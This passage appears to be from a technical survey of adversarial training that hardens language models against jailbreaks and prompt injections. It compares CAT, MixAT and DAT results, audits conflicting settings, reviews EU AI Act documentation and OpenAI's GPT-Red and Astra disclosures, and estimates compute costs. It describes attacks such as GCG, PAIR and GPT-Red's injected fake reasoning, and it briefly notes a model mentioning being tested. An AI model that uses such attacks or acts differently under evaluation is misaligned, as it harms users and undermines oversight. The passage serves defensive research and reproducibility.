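| Training weights | Test weights | CAT: at-least-one ASR | CAT: MMLU | *MixAT*: at-least-one ASR | *MixAT*: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4-bit | 67.5% | 54.5% | 15.0% | 55.8% |
| Unquantised | 4-bit | 87.5% | 55.0% | 15.0% | 56.3% |
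| Unquantised | Unquantised | 90.0% | 56.9% | 22.5% | 57.9% |

The researchers conclude that quantisation makes the models slightly more robust and less capable. The loss of capability is consistent: running an unquantised model in 4 bits lowered its MMLU score by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points for both methods and the original Zephyr. The gain in robustness is less certain. When the researchers attacked a single CAT model three times with fresh attacks, the at-least-one ASR was 70%, 40% and 55%, so differences of 20 points between two CAT models could arise by chance.

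**Attack steps and retention weight.** The loss in Hu and colleagues' distributional adversarial training (DAT) includes a retention term, which penalises the model for changing its answers to harmless prompts. They trained Llama3-8B models with different numbers of attack steps and different weights on this term, then plotted each model's resistance to prompts written by a diffusion model against the share of XSTest requests it answered. Changing the settings moved the models along a trade-off curve, where models that answered more requests were generally easier to attack. DAT did better than CAT and MixAT across the curve. A lucky choice of settings can't explain this result, so it is stronger evidence for the method than a comparison of one pair of models would be.

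It also means "DAT" refers to more than one model. In the main results, diffusion-written prompts succeeded on 32% of requests against the Llama3-8B version. In another experiment, they succeeded on 22% against a model trained on the same 16 prompts per behaviour. That model answered about 40% of XSTest requests, compared with 46% for the main version, so it was probably trained with different weights or steps. The paper lists settings only for the main version.

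**Number and choice of prompts.** Hu and colleagues also varied the training prompts. With one good diffusion-written prompt per harmful behaviour, the attack success rate was 54%, and with 16 it was 22%. XSTest scores stayed about the same. The filter, which keeps the 16 most effective of 1,000 candidates, mattered at least as much as the number of prompts. When the researchers kept the 16 least effective instead, the attack success rate was 61%. A configuration that records only the generator and the number of prompts therefore omits a step that much of the result depends on.

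### An audit of the CAT paper

The paper by Xhonneux and colleagues is a useful test of the checklist because later work builds on it. *MixAT*, for example, states a handful of settings and takes the rest from CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues list far more settings than many papers do, and in the conference's reproducibility checklist they answer that everything needed is there. Comparing the main text, the appendix and the tables nevertheless turns up several conflicts:

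| Setting | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Radius for Gemma-2B and Phi-3-Mini | 0.1 in the text | 0.3 in the table of CAT settings |
| β for Phi-3-Mini with CAPO | 0.5 in the text | 0.25 in the table of CAPO settings |
| β for Mistral-7B with CAPO | "X" in the text | No entry in the table |
| Harmless examples for each harmful one | 7 | 8 |
| Harmless examples in a CAT batch | 56, from the batch size and ratio | 54 in the compute formula |
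| Effect of a larger radius in CAPO | More robust and less useful | Less robust and more useful |
| Method used on Zephyr-7B | CAT in the text and settings | CAPO in the results table |

Some of these are harmless. The "X" looks like an unfilled placeholder, and no published result depends on it because the paper reports no CAPO model for Mistral-7B. A ratio of 0.875 means 56 harmless and 8 harmful examples in a batch of 64. Replacing 54 with 56 in the compute formula raises CAT's total by 1.3%, from 234,000 passes through the model to 237,120. The Zephyr label is also easy to correct, because the paper gives CAT settings for that model but no CAPO settings.

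The discrepancy in the radius matters more, because the radius trades usefulness for robustness and a threefold difference is large. It also affects the comparison between CAT and CAPO. The table of CAPO settings gives a radius of 0.1 for Gemma-2B and 0.05 for Phi-3-Mini. If both tables are right, CAT used three times CAPO's radius on Gemma and six times on Phi-3-Mini. Phi-3-Mini refused more harmless commands after CAT than after CAPO, which seemed to favour CAPO's loss, but the wider radius alone could have caused the extra refusals. If the text is right, both methods used the same radius on Gemma and CAT's was twice CAPO's on Phi-3-Mini, which makes the loss a more plausible explanation.

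The two values of β for Phi-3-Mini also differ enough to matter. The model withstood GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on every request, which is the paper's best result, and a team trying to repeat that result would have to guess which value produced it.

The main text's account of the radius's effect is more believable than the appendix's, which probably comes from reading a graph in the wrong direction. The appendix describes GCG's loss falling from 14.9 to nearly zero as the radius grows from 0.0125 to 0.1, which would mean that training against a stronger attack made the model easier for GCG to attack. This also conflicts with the main results. A loss near zero would mean that GCG almost always made the harmful opening nearly certain, but it succeeded only 17.5% of the time against the Gemma model trained with CAPO, which has a radius of 0.1 in the settings table.

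A configuration must record formulas as carefully as numbers. Besides the reversed inequality in CAT's cut-offs, the appendix prints the complete training loss with signs that may be wrong. In the attack formula, *L* is a loss that falls as an answer becomes more likely. If *L* means the same in the appendix, minimising the printed expression teaches the model to give the harmful answer and avoid the refusal. The expression works only if *L* now means the log-probability or if the optimiser maximises the expression. An experienced reader will see what Xhonneux and colleagues intended, but someone who translates the formula directly into code may not.

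The appendix's list of settings is described as full, but it also omits the random seed and the rank of the adapters, which are placed on all linear layers. Xhonneux and colleagues say that repeated runs would have taken too much compute, so there is no measured spread to compare a new run with. The base checkpoint for Phi-3-Mini is uncertain too, because the version cited in the paper is in GGUF, a file format intended for running a finished model rather than training it. Presumably the team trained the ordinary version.

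Public code fills many of these gaps, and *MixAT* used it to retrain CAT. The code shows what the program does with a given set of options, but a team also needs the options used to train each published model. If a radius is disputed, the best evidence would be a log or settings file saved during the original run.

### One name, two procedures

A complete configuration also helps to establish whether two papers are testing the same method. Hu and colleagues compare DAT with a baseline that appears in their results as CAT, but they trained it differently from Xhonneux and colleagues. They explain three changes, which they also made to the embedding attack and losses inside DAT:

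- They removed the cut-offs on the toward and away losses.
- They set the radius to infinity, so that only the number of steps limits the attack.
- They replaced the utility loss, which trains the model to reproduce answers from a chat data set, with a penalty for moving away from its own original answers.

With *p*<sub>0</sub> for the original model's probabilities and *p*<sub>θ</sub> for those of the model in training, the new retention loss on harmless prompts is

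$$L_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The original utility loss keeps changing the model whenever its answers differ from the data set's, even if they are better. The new loss is lowest when the answers stay as they were. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this helps most when the chat data are of lower quality than the model's own answers.

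The settings tables show further differences. The original values below are for Mistral-7B, because Xhonneux and colleagues did not train Llama3-8B.

| Setting | Original CAT, Mistral-7B | CAT in Hu and colleagues, Llama3-8B | DAT, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.05 of average embedding size | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Attack steps | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Attack step size | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
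| Loss cut-offs | −5 (away), 0.5 (toward) | None | None |
| Loss on harmless data | Utility loss, weight 1 | KL loss, weight 0.25 | KL loss, weight 0.45 |
| Harmless share of data | 87.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Batch size | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Epochs | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 256 | 128 | 128 |
| Quantisation | 4-bit | None | None |

Removing the radius makes the step size much more important. If the altered attack still changes every number in an embedding by one full step, its 20 steps of 0.1 can shift each number by up to 2 in total, which is 2,000 times the 0.001 possible with ten steps of 0.0001. Hu and colleagues describe the number of steps as the only limit on the attack's strength, but the step size limits it just as much.

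They changed the retention loss and dropped the cut-offs because preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures, suggested a better balance between robustness and usefulness. They removed the radius to have fewer settings to tune. These changes may well have improved the baseline, and using the same attack and losses in both methods is a sensible way to measure what the diffusion-written prompts add. But the results give little evidence of how the original CAT would compare with DAT, and anyone who copies the CAT row into another paper will attribute the modified version's numbers to the original.

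Even the comparison between the altered CAT and DAT isn't perfectly matched. Hu and colleagues write that they tuned the settings on CAT, transferred them to DAT, and used the same optimiser settings and number of updates for both. However, their tables list different learning rates, batch sizes and retention weights for the two methods on Llama3-8B. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT's inner attack takes 40 steps and CAT's takes 20. The update counts are also hard to reconcile. DAT uses four harmful prompts per update, half of each batch, so six passes over its 1,600 harmful prompts take 2,400 updates. CAT uses eight per update, so it would need 3,200 harmful prompts to reach 2,400 updates in six passes. The paper doesn't give the size of CAT's harmful data set.

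These differences are unlikely to explain DAT's main advantage. On Llama3-8B, diffusion-written prompts succeeded on 88% of requests against the model trained with the altered CAT and 32% against the model trained with DAT. In the experiment with 1 to 16 prompts per behaviour, the training prompts themselves had a large effect. The size of the advantage is less certain, particularly on Qwen2.5-14B, where DAT also trained against a longer attack.

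Comparing papers by method name can easily mislead readers here. *MixAT* reports that PAIR succeeded 70% of the time against a Llama3-8B model retrained with CAT's public code, slightly more often than against the original model. Hu and colleagues found that PAIR's success rate fell from 30% on the original model to 13% on their version of CAT. Their altered training may have made the model more resistant to PAIR. But the two groups also ran PAIR with different attacker models and different numbers of attempts, so the published figures can't separate a better defence from a weaker test.

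The same problem can arise within a single paper. Sheshadri and colleagues trained both Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B with a combination of refusal training, embedding attacks and latent attacks, which they call by one name for both models. But they preserved ordinary ability in Llama2-7B by training on UltraChat answers and in Llama3-8B by using the KL penalty, which they found generally worked better. A difference between the two models' results may therefore come from the retention loss as well as from the models.

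## What law, publishers and developers put on record

Readers can spot the conflicts in the CAT paper because Xhonneux and colleagues published most of their settings. Companies that harden commercial models publish far fewer. European law and the companies' own judgement determine what they record and who may read it, while academic researchers mainly answer to the conferences that publish them.

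### Conference papers

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the CAT paper, requires a completed checklist with every submission. In the 2024 version, researchers must state whether their paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, including hyperparameters and how they chose them. Other questions cover code and data, error bars, and the hardware and running time of each experiment. The checklist addresses random seeds only indirectly, by requiring researchers who report error bars to explain what kind of variation the bars capture. Researchers may answer "no" to a question if they give a reason.

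These questions cover most of the details needed to describe a configuration, but researchers report the answers themselves. No one has to rerun the training or compare the appendix with the main text, so conflicts like those in the CAT paper can go unnoticed.

In its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes adversarial training as repeatedly generating adversarial examples during training and adding them to the training data with their correct labels. NIST warns that the method takes a lot of compute and tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Because the definition relies on correct labels, it fits image classifiers better than chat models. It doesn't specify which settings developers should record.

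### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk. It presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The technical documentation must cover the training process, including the methods and main design choices, as well as computing resources, training time and energy consumption (Annex XI, Section 1, as published by the compliance firm Prighter).

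The second section applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires providers to describe in detail how they evaluated the model, including the results, criteria and metrics. They must also describe, "where applicable", their adversarial testing and any "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".

A provider could carry out adversarial testing without adversarial training by attacking its finished model, documenting every successful attack and leaving the weights unchanged. Adversarial training fits most naturally under model adaptations, or under training methods for a model without systemic risk, but neither entry names it. A provider could cover the subject by writing that it had fine-tuned its model to resist attacks found by an automated red-teamer, without giving a second team the attack's settings, the losses or the number of updates. The AI Office, which supervises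 these models for the European Commission, would have to decide whether that description was detailed enough.

The compute entry has a similar gap. It covers the whole model's training, so a provider can report one total without showing how much compute went into hardening. The first section also requires its contents only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", according to the text reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX. This spares small developers some paperwork, but it leaves no fixed minimum level of detail.

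Free and open-source models are exempt from the Annex XI documentation and from the information that providers must give to companies building on a model, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). Models with systemic risk are not exempt. Most of the open models that researchers have hardened have 7 or 8 billion parameters and are well below the compute threshold for systemic risk, so the law requires no technical documentation for them if their licences are free.

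The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Hill (2025) explained in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office could enforce them one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. On that timetable, enforcement for new models began a month before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, in September 2026.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form on which a provider can compile the required information. The *Model Documentation Form* marks each item for one or more of three readers:

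- **The AI Office** receives information only when it asks for it. It must state its legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for the items it strictly needs.
- **National authorities** have to go through the AI Office, under the same conditions.
- **Downstream providers**, which build the model into their own products, should receive their items without having to ask.

The public cannot read this documentation, so a company could keep a complete record of a hardening run that no outsider has seen.

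A downstream provider that builds an email agent, for example, would like to know whether the underlying model was trained to resist instructions hidden in emails. But *Annex XII*, which sets out what information these providers receive, mainly covers how to integrate the model and has no entry for adversarial testing or alignment.

According to the European Commission, the Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Under the chapter, signatories are expected to evaluate a model throughout its life and to keep assessing whether their safety measures work. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for companies that follow the chapter. Its headings include safety mitigations, their effectiveness, independent external assessors and the contents of a model report. A company that filled it in carefully would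 record that it had trained against attacks and how well the model then resisted them. This record would help a regulator judge the risk, but it wouldn't contain enough detail for another developer to repeat the training.

### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its public account of the model's tests and safeguards, states that the company used adversarial training against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For prompt injections, OpenAI extended an approach that *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) had described two months earlier. GPT-Red is an attacker model that learns by playing against defender models, and OpenAI adds GPT-Red's attacks to the training of production models.

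The table compares the settings in the card's passages on training and robustness with those in the research paper's description of training.

| Kind of setting | OpenAI's card for Astra | Wallace and colleagues on GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | None | GPT-5.5 for the attacker; none for GPT-5.6 |
| What an injection may change | User messages or third-party content | One tool response, a few unprivileged files or one lower-priority message |
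| Models used in training | GPT-Red's approach; other attackers unnamed | GPT-Red and past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5 as defenders |
| Rewards | None | When each side earns a reward, but no weights |
| Data | Kinds of source, without amounts | Kinds of task, without amounts |
| Compute | None for training | "Roughly similar" to the reinforcement learning of recent GPT-5 models |
| Optimiser settings and seeds | None | None |

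The card is much more exact about test results. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate announcement, OpenAI credits "new training techniques" for the improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also mentions new techniques but doesn't describe them. The scores can't isolate the effect of these techniques, because the two models differ in many other ways. The comparison also favours Astra, since the prompts came from attackers OpenAI had told to break its earlier models.

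The card's one large compute figure is also for testing. OpenAI estimates that part of its automated red-teaming took 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, counting only the compute used by the model under test.

Wallace and colleagues disclose considerably more, including how they chose the training attacks. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. Training on the stronger half might produce a noticeably different model, since Hu and colleagues got one when they changed which prompts written by a diffusion model they kept.

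The public descriptions don't make clear whether GPT-5.6 went through adversarial training with live attacks from GPT-Red, static adversarial training or data augmentation. Wallace and colleagues write that they generated attacks during GPT-5.6's training, which suggests that the attacks could adapt. But they measured the attacks' strength against "a defender model" that they don't identify, and they divided a set of attacks in half, which suggests a fixed collection. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), adds only that OpenAI generated the injections after GPT-Red had finished its own training.

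The two documents also differ on which model was the first to be trained this way. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red's precursors as early as GPT-5.2, while the announcement says GPT-5.3. A researcher who needs a baseline model without this training wouldn't know whether GPT-5.2 qualifies.

### The argument over publishing more

OpenAI says the card's account of its safeguards summarizes an internal report, which contains further details that could help attackers. It keeps GPT-Red internal for the same reason. The case for withholding GPT-Red is strong. In a reconstruction of a public prompt-injection contest, it found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Anyone who obtained it could use it against other companies' agents as well as OpenAI's.

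The case is less clear for individual attacks. An early version of GPT-Red learned to plant text resembling an agent's own reasoning, which the agent then treated as its own conclusions. Such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wallace and colleagues found that the attacks worked on a wide range of models, so publishing them could have exposed users of models that had not yet been trained to resist them. But another research group independently discovered the same kind of attack at about the same time, so secrecy would have gained little time. Other developers also can't train against an attack until they know about it.

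Publishing most training settings carries much less risk, because an attacker gains little from knowing the learning rate, the number of runs or the share of harmless data. The perturbation set is more sensitive, since it suggests which attacks the model has never encountered. But Wallace and colleagues published a fairly precise description of what GPT-Red was allowed to change, so OpenAI evidently considered that risk acceptable. Competition seems a more plausible reason than security for withholding details such as optimiser settings, although OpenAI doesn't cite it.

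When a developer withholds its training attacks, outsiders can't check how new its test attacks are. OpenAI says that half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. This is a sensible precaution, but two attackers can still write similar prompts, especially if they started from the same model. OpenAI also describes the attackers in its tests with longer conversations as "quite different" from those it used in training, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing both sets.

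### What an auditor could settle

Several outside organisations had more access to Astra than ordinary users:

- Four private red-teaming companies used a testing interface that revealed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.
- SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, tested a version without refusal training for biology as well as versions with safeguards.
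- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version and could read its reasoning on two of them.

This access helps to measure a model's behaviour but reveals little about how training changed the model. Gaps in access can also spoil comparisons of behaviour. Apollo Research could not read the reasoning of Astra's direct predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead when measuring how often Astra mentioned being tested.

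An auditor with confidential access to the training records could answer several questions that testing the finished model can't:

| Question | What the auditor would need |
|---|---|
| Were the test attacks new? | The attacks from both training and testing |
| Did the attacks adapt as the model learned? | Logs of when each attack was generated and against which checkpoint |
| Did the developer pick the best of many runs? | A list of all the runs and their results |
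| How much did the attacks contribute? | Two models whose training differed only in the attacks |

The last comparison would take too much compute at the scale of a production model, but developers may already have run smaller versions of it. Wallace and colleagues, for instance, trained a smaller GPT-5 model against a self-play attacker and against attackers that did not learn, and training against the self-play attacker produced the most robust defender. An auditor could check whether the runs differed only in the attacker and whether different seeds gave the same result.

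The auditor would also need to establish which version of the model each result belongs to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations that have different safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with and without its production safeguards.

None of these checks requires a developer to publish its attacks. For example, the auditor could report how much the training and test attacks overlap without printing either set. OpenAI has already shared unpublished biological threat scenarios with selected outsiders, so confidential review of sensitive material is possible in practice. But such an audit can only confirm that a developer's account is accurate. Repeating the training would still require the developer's checkpoints, attacker models and judges, which no outside team has.

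## Compute cost

Published estimates of the compute needed for adversarial training vary enormously, partly because researchers use three different measures. The first is model passes, the number of times an example goes forward or backward through the model, which doesn't depend on the hardware. The second is GPU-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they run, which also depends on how fast the processors are and how well the software uses them. The third is cost in money, which also depends on rental prices and the fees for any model that another company hosts.

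Comparisons of compute can depend heavily on the measure used. Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2, which runs GCG during training, takes 299 times as many passes through the model as their embedding-based method, CAT. In *MixAT*, R2D2 takes only about ten times as many GPU-hours as CAT.

### Counting passes

Xhonneux and colleagues calculate the number of passes from each method's settings. Suppose a run makes *T* updates, each on *b*<sub>u</sub> ordinary examples and *b*<sub>h</sub> harmful requests, and attacks each harmful request for *K* steps. For CAT and CAPO, the total is

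$$N = 2T\,(b_u + 2b_h + K b_h)$$

A harmful request counts twice in the update because the loss uses the probabilities of two answers, the refusal and the harmful target. The attack adds *K* more forward passes per request, and the leading factor of 2 accounts for one backward pass per forward pass.

R2D2 needs a different formula because each round of GCG takes 513 forward passes (one for the gradient and 512 for the candidates) and only one backward pass:

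$$N_{\text{R2D2}} = 2T\,(b_u + 2b_h) + 514\,T K b_h$$

The table applies these formulas to the settings that Xhonneux and colleagues use. It keeps their figure of 54 harmless examples for CAT, which should probably be 56.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Harmful requests per update | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Harmless examples per update | 224 | 54 | 0 |
| Attack steps | 5 | 10 | 10 |
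| Passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Attacks in the whole run | 64,000 | 6,240 | 23,040 |
| Passes for all attacks | 164,480,000 | 124,800 | 460,800 |
| Passes for all updates | 1,152,000 | 109,200 | 92,160 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

The factor of 299 is therefore the ratio of R2D2's passes to CAPO's. R2D2 takes 708 times as many passes as CAT. CAPO takes more than twice as many as CAT because it attacks all 64 examples in each batch, all of them harmful requests, while CAT attacks only eight.

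GCG accounts for over 99% of R2D2's passes, so only a search that needs fewer passes would reduce the total much. The attack accounts for just over half of CAT's passes, and removing it entirely would still leave 47%. Reducing CAPO's attack from ten steps to one would save more, cutting its total by three quarters to 138,240 passes, and one-step training seemed to work about as well on Gemma-2B.

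The count for CAPO is slightly too low because it leaves out the frozen copy of the original model, which must also process both answers to every request. Running the copy again at each update would add 46,080 forward passes, or 8%. A developer could avoid most of these passes by saving the copy's results, since it always receives the same clean prompts.

The estimate for R2D2 is much more uncertain. Its public code uses 32 prompts per update, but Mazeika and colleagues describe eight prompts per update and only 500 updates. With their figures, R2D2 would run 4,000 attacks instead of 64,000, and the search would take about 10.3 million passes. R2D2 would then take about 19 times as many passes as CAPO and 44 times as many as CAT. The embedding attack would still take far less compute, but the published factor would shrink by more than 90%.

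### When a backward pass counts double

Adding forward and backward passes together treats them as equally expensive. Many estimates of training compute instead count a backward pass as two forward ones. The reason is easiest to see in a single linear layer, which multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*:

$$y = Wx$$

The backward pass starts with *g*, the gradient of the loss with respect to *y*, and computes two products:

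$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W^{\top} g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = g\,x^{\top}$$

Backpropagation passes the gradient with respect to *x* to the previous layer, and the optimiser uses the gradient with respect to *W* to update the weights. Computing each gradient takes about as much arithmetic as the forward multiplication. A backward pass therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes when training updates all the weights.

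An attack doesn't update the weights and needs only the gradient with respect to *x*, so its backward pass takes about as much compute as one forward pass. The backward pass for training LoRA adapters takes roughly the same amount, because the large matrices stay frozen and the adapters are small. Both estimates hold only if the software skips the weight gradients it doesn't need.

Counting every backward pass as two forward passes would give R2D2 about 166.5 million forward-pass equivalents and CAPO about 829,000, a ratio of 201. This raises CAPO's total by half but barely changes R2D2's, because nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes. But CAPO uses its backward passes for embedding attacks and LoRA updates, where counting them double is wrong, so the ratio of 299 from counting them once is the better estimate for these two sets of settings.

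Neither weighting accounts for text length. A pass over a long chat takes more compute than one over a short request, and CAT truncates its examples at 256 tokens, CAPO at 128. Two runs with the same number of passes can therefore need quite different amounts of compute.

### From passes to hours

Xhonneux and colleagues also timed single updates with Mistral-7B on one A100. R2D2 took 1,567.8 seconds, while CAT and CAPO took 3.2 seconds each. Multiplied by the number of updates, these times disagree with the GPU-hours in *MixAT* for both R2D2 and CAT:

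| Basis | R2D2, A100-hours | CAT, A100-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per update in Xhonneux and colleagues, times the number of updates | 871 | 0.7 | about 1,260 |
| Whole runs on 7B models in *MixAT* | 128 | 13.3 | 9.6 |

*MixAT* cites Mazeika and colleagues for R2D2's training time of 16 hours on eight A100s. For CAT, it reports its own measurement of 6 hours and 40 minutes on two A100s.

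The number of attacks explains part of the gap for R2D2. *MixAT* lists 2,000 updates beside the 128 GPU-hours, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates for the run that took this long. The speed of GCG also differs from one group to another. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes for one prompt on a 7B model. The *MixAT* researchers estimate six days for 240 prompts on one A100, or 36 minutes each. Assuming 500 rounds per prompt, the standard number, these figures give the time per round, and the timing by Xhonneux and colleagues gives a third value:

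| GCG speed from | Seconds per round | Search time with 8 prompts and 500 updates | Search time with 32 prompts and 2,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 2.4 | 13 hours | 213 hours |
| *MixAT* | 4.3 | 24 hours | 384 hours |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | 9.8 | 54 hours | 871 hours |

The reported 128 GPU-hours are more than twice the highest estimate for the smaller run and well below the lowest for the larger one. The smaller run would fit the reported figure if the weight updates took most of the time or if the eight GPUs were often idle, but Mazeika and colleagues don't break the time down. A log of the original run would show which settings they used.

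For CAT, the discrepancy goes the other way. In *MixAT*, an update takes about 32 seconds on two A100s, ten times the 3.2 seconds that Xhonneux and colleagues measured on one. Their figure is also suspicious because a CAPO update supposedly takes the same time, even though it involves 1,536 passes and a CAT update only 300. CAPO's shorter examples might explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Perhaps the timing covered only part of a batch, although their paper defines it as the time for a full update.

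For a developer planning a run, the whole-run figures are the safer guide because they include loading data, moving it between processors and everything else that timing an update can miss. By those figures, R2D2 is about ten times as expensive as CAT. The factor of 299 is a fair description of the arithmetic in one version of R2D2, but not a sound basis for estimating a GPU bill.

### What a run costs in money

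*MixAT* estimates training costs for four models. Its estimates work out to about $1.50 an hour for an A100 and $5 for an H200, a newer processor with more memory. On the same basis, R2D2 costs $192.

| Model | CAT | LAT | MixAT | MixAT with 10% GCG prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 13.3 A100-hours, $20.0 | 1.7 H200-hours, $8.3 | 2.1 H200-hours, $10.6 | 16.0 H200-hours, $80.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 21.5 A100-hours, $32.3 | 1.4 H200-hours, $7.1 | 1.7 H200-hours, $8.3 | 12.8 H200-hours, $64.2 |
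| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3 H200-hours, $56.7 | 2.3 H200-hours, $11.3 | 6.0 H200-hours, $30.2 | 48.5 H200-hours, $242.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.7 H200-hours, $113.3 | – | 10.5 H200-hours, $52.7 | – |

GPU-hours are hard to compare across processors, so they give little indication of cost unless a paper names the processor. The MixAT paper reports training Llama3-8B with MixAT on three A100s and again on a single H200. The A100 run took almost nine times as many GPU-hours (14.5 against 1.7) but cost only 2.6 times as much ($21.9 against $8.3). For Zephyr-7B, the A100 run took four times as many GPU-hours, but the two runs cost nearly the same.

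The MixAT paper concludes that MixAT needs less compute than CAT. This is true of the runs it compares, but MixAT made 300 updates and CAT made 760. On Zephyr-7B with A100s, each MixAT update took about 96 GPU-seconds and each CAT update about 63. If CAT had also run for 300 updates, it would have used about a third less compute than MixAT. Part of MixAT's extra time per update probably comes from its paraphrases, which are usually longer than the original requests. A run on paraphrases alone, with no embedding attack, took 68 GPU-seconds per update.

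LAT's compute cost is low partly because it trained for only 100 updates. Each update on Zephyr-7B took 60 seconds on an H200, more than twice as long as a MixAT update on the same GPU.

Adding GCG prompts multiplies the cost of MixAT by about eight on all three models tested. The paper's text gives factors of both five and eight, but its cost table supports eight. The extra 14 hours on Zephyr-7B are plausible. If MixAT attacks eight requests per batch, as CAT does, the run includes about 240 GCG prompts, which leaves three and a half minutes for each. At Mazeika and colleagues' speed, 100 rounds of GCG would take four minutes.

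On Qwen2.5-14B, the GCG prompts lowered the at-least-one ASR from 15% to 5%, a difference of four of the 40 test requests, for an extra $212. Whether they are worth it depends on what else a developer would do with the compute. The researchers consider the extra compute too large in practice, which is reasonable for a team that plans many runs, but $212 is a small sum for a company about to release a model.

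MixAT's compute cost grew roughly in line with model size across the four models. H200-hours rose fivefold from 7 to 32 billion parameters, a 4.6-fold increase in size, but the growth was uneven. Llama3-8B took less time than the slightly smaller Zephyr-7B, and Qwen2.5-14B took more than three times as long as Llama3-8B. Memory use also grew, from about 52 GB for Zephyr-7B on an H200 to 198 GB for Qwen2.5-32B, so a larger model may need several GPUs even for a short run.

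### Cheaper updates and cheaper attacks

Embedding and latent attacks need much less compute than GCG, but every step still runs most of the model forward and backward. In LAT with eight attack steps, the attack takes about two-thirds of the arithmetic. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the compute used by both the attack and the rest of the training step. Their language models sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, so an attack succeeds when it changes a correct label.

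Their update uses representation fine-tuning, which freezes all the original weights and edits the model's activations at one layer. With *h* for the activations of one token, the edit is

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix *R* picks out 64 directions in the activations. The edit replaces the part of *h* that lies along them with a learned value, *Wh* + *b*. Training changes only *R*, *W* and *b*, which amount to between 0.007% and 0.02% of the model's parameters.

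Researchers often apply such an edit only to the last token, since a classifier reads its answer there. He et al. prove that an attack can still disturb earlier tokens, and that attention carries the disturbance to the last token in the next layer. In their test on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the GCG attack succeeded 61% of the time when the edit covered one token and 26% when it covered the last 20. Edits close to the model's final layer also worked badly, probably because the disturbance had already spread too far.

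To make the attack cheaper, He and colleagues search for perturbations on a reduced copy of the model, then apply them to the full one. The copy lacks a quarter of the neurons in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately and contain about two-thirds of the parameters. The choice of neurons depends on a score computed from clean training examples:

$$s_j = \sum \left|\,a_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

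Here *a<sub>j</sub>* is the activation of neuron *j*, and the sum runs over examples and tokens. A neuron scores highly if it is active and changing its activation would change the loss. Removing the lowest-scoring quarter of neurons cut the arithmetic per update by about 20% on Pythia and raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing a random quarter instead gave a success rate of 95%. With half its neurons removed, the copy produced attacks so poor that GCG succeeded 89% of the time against the trained model.

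For sentiment classification of film reviews, the table gives the compute per update, in trillions of floating-point operations (FLOPs), and the success rate of GCG attacks after training.

| Model | R2D2 | LAT | CAT | He and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,750; 58% | 167; 2% | 185; 8% | 140; 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 331; 35% | 66; 10% | 76; 35% | 39; 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 162; 19% | 29; 14% | 32; 19% | 20; 33% |

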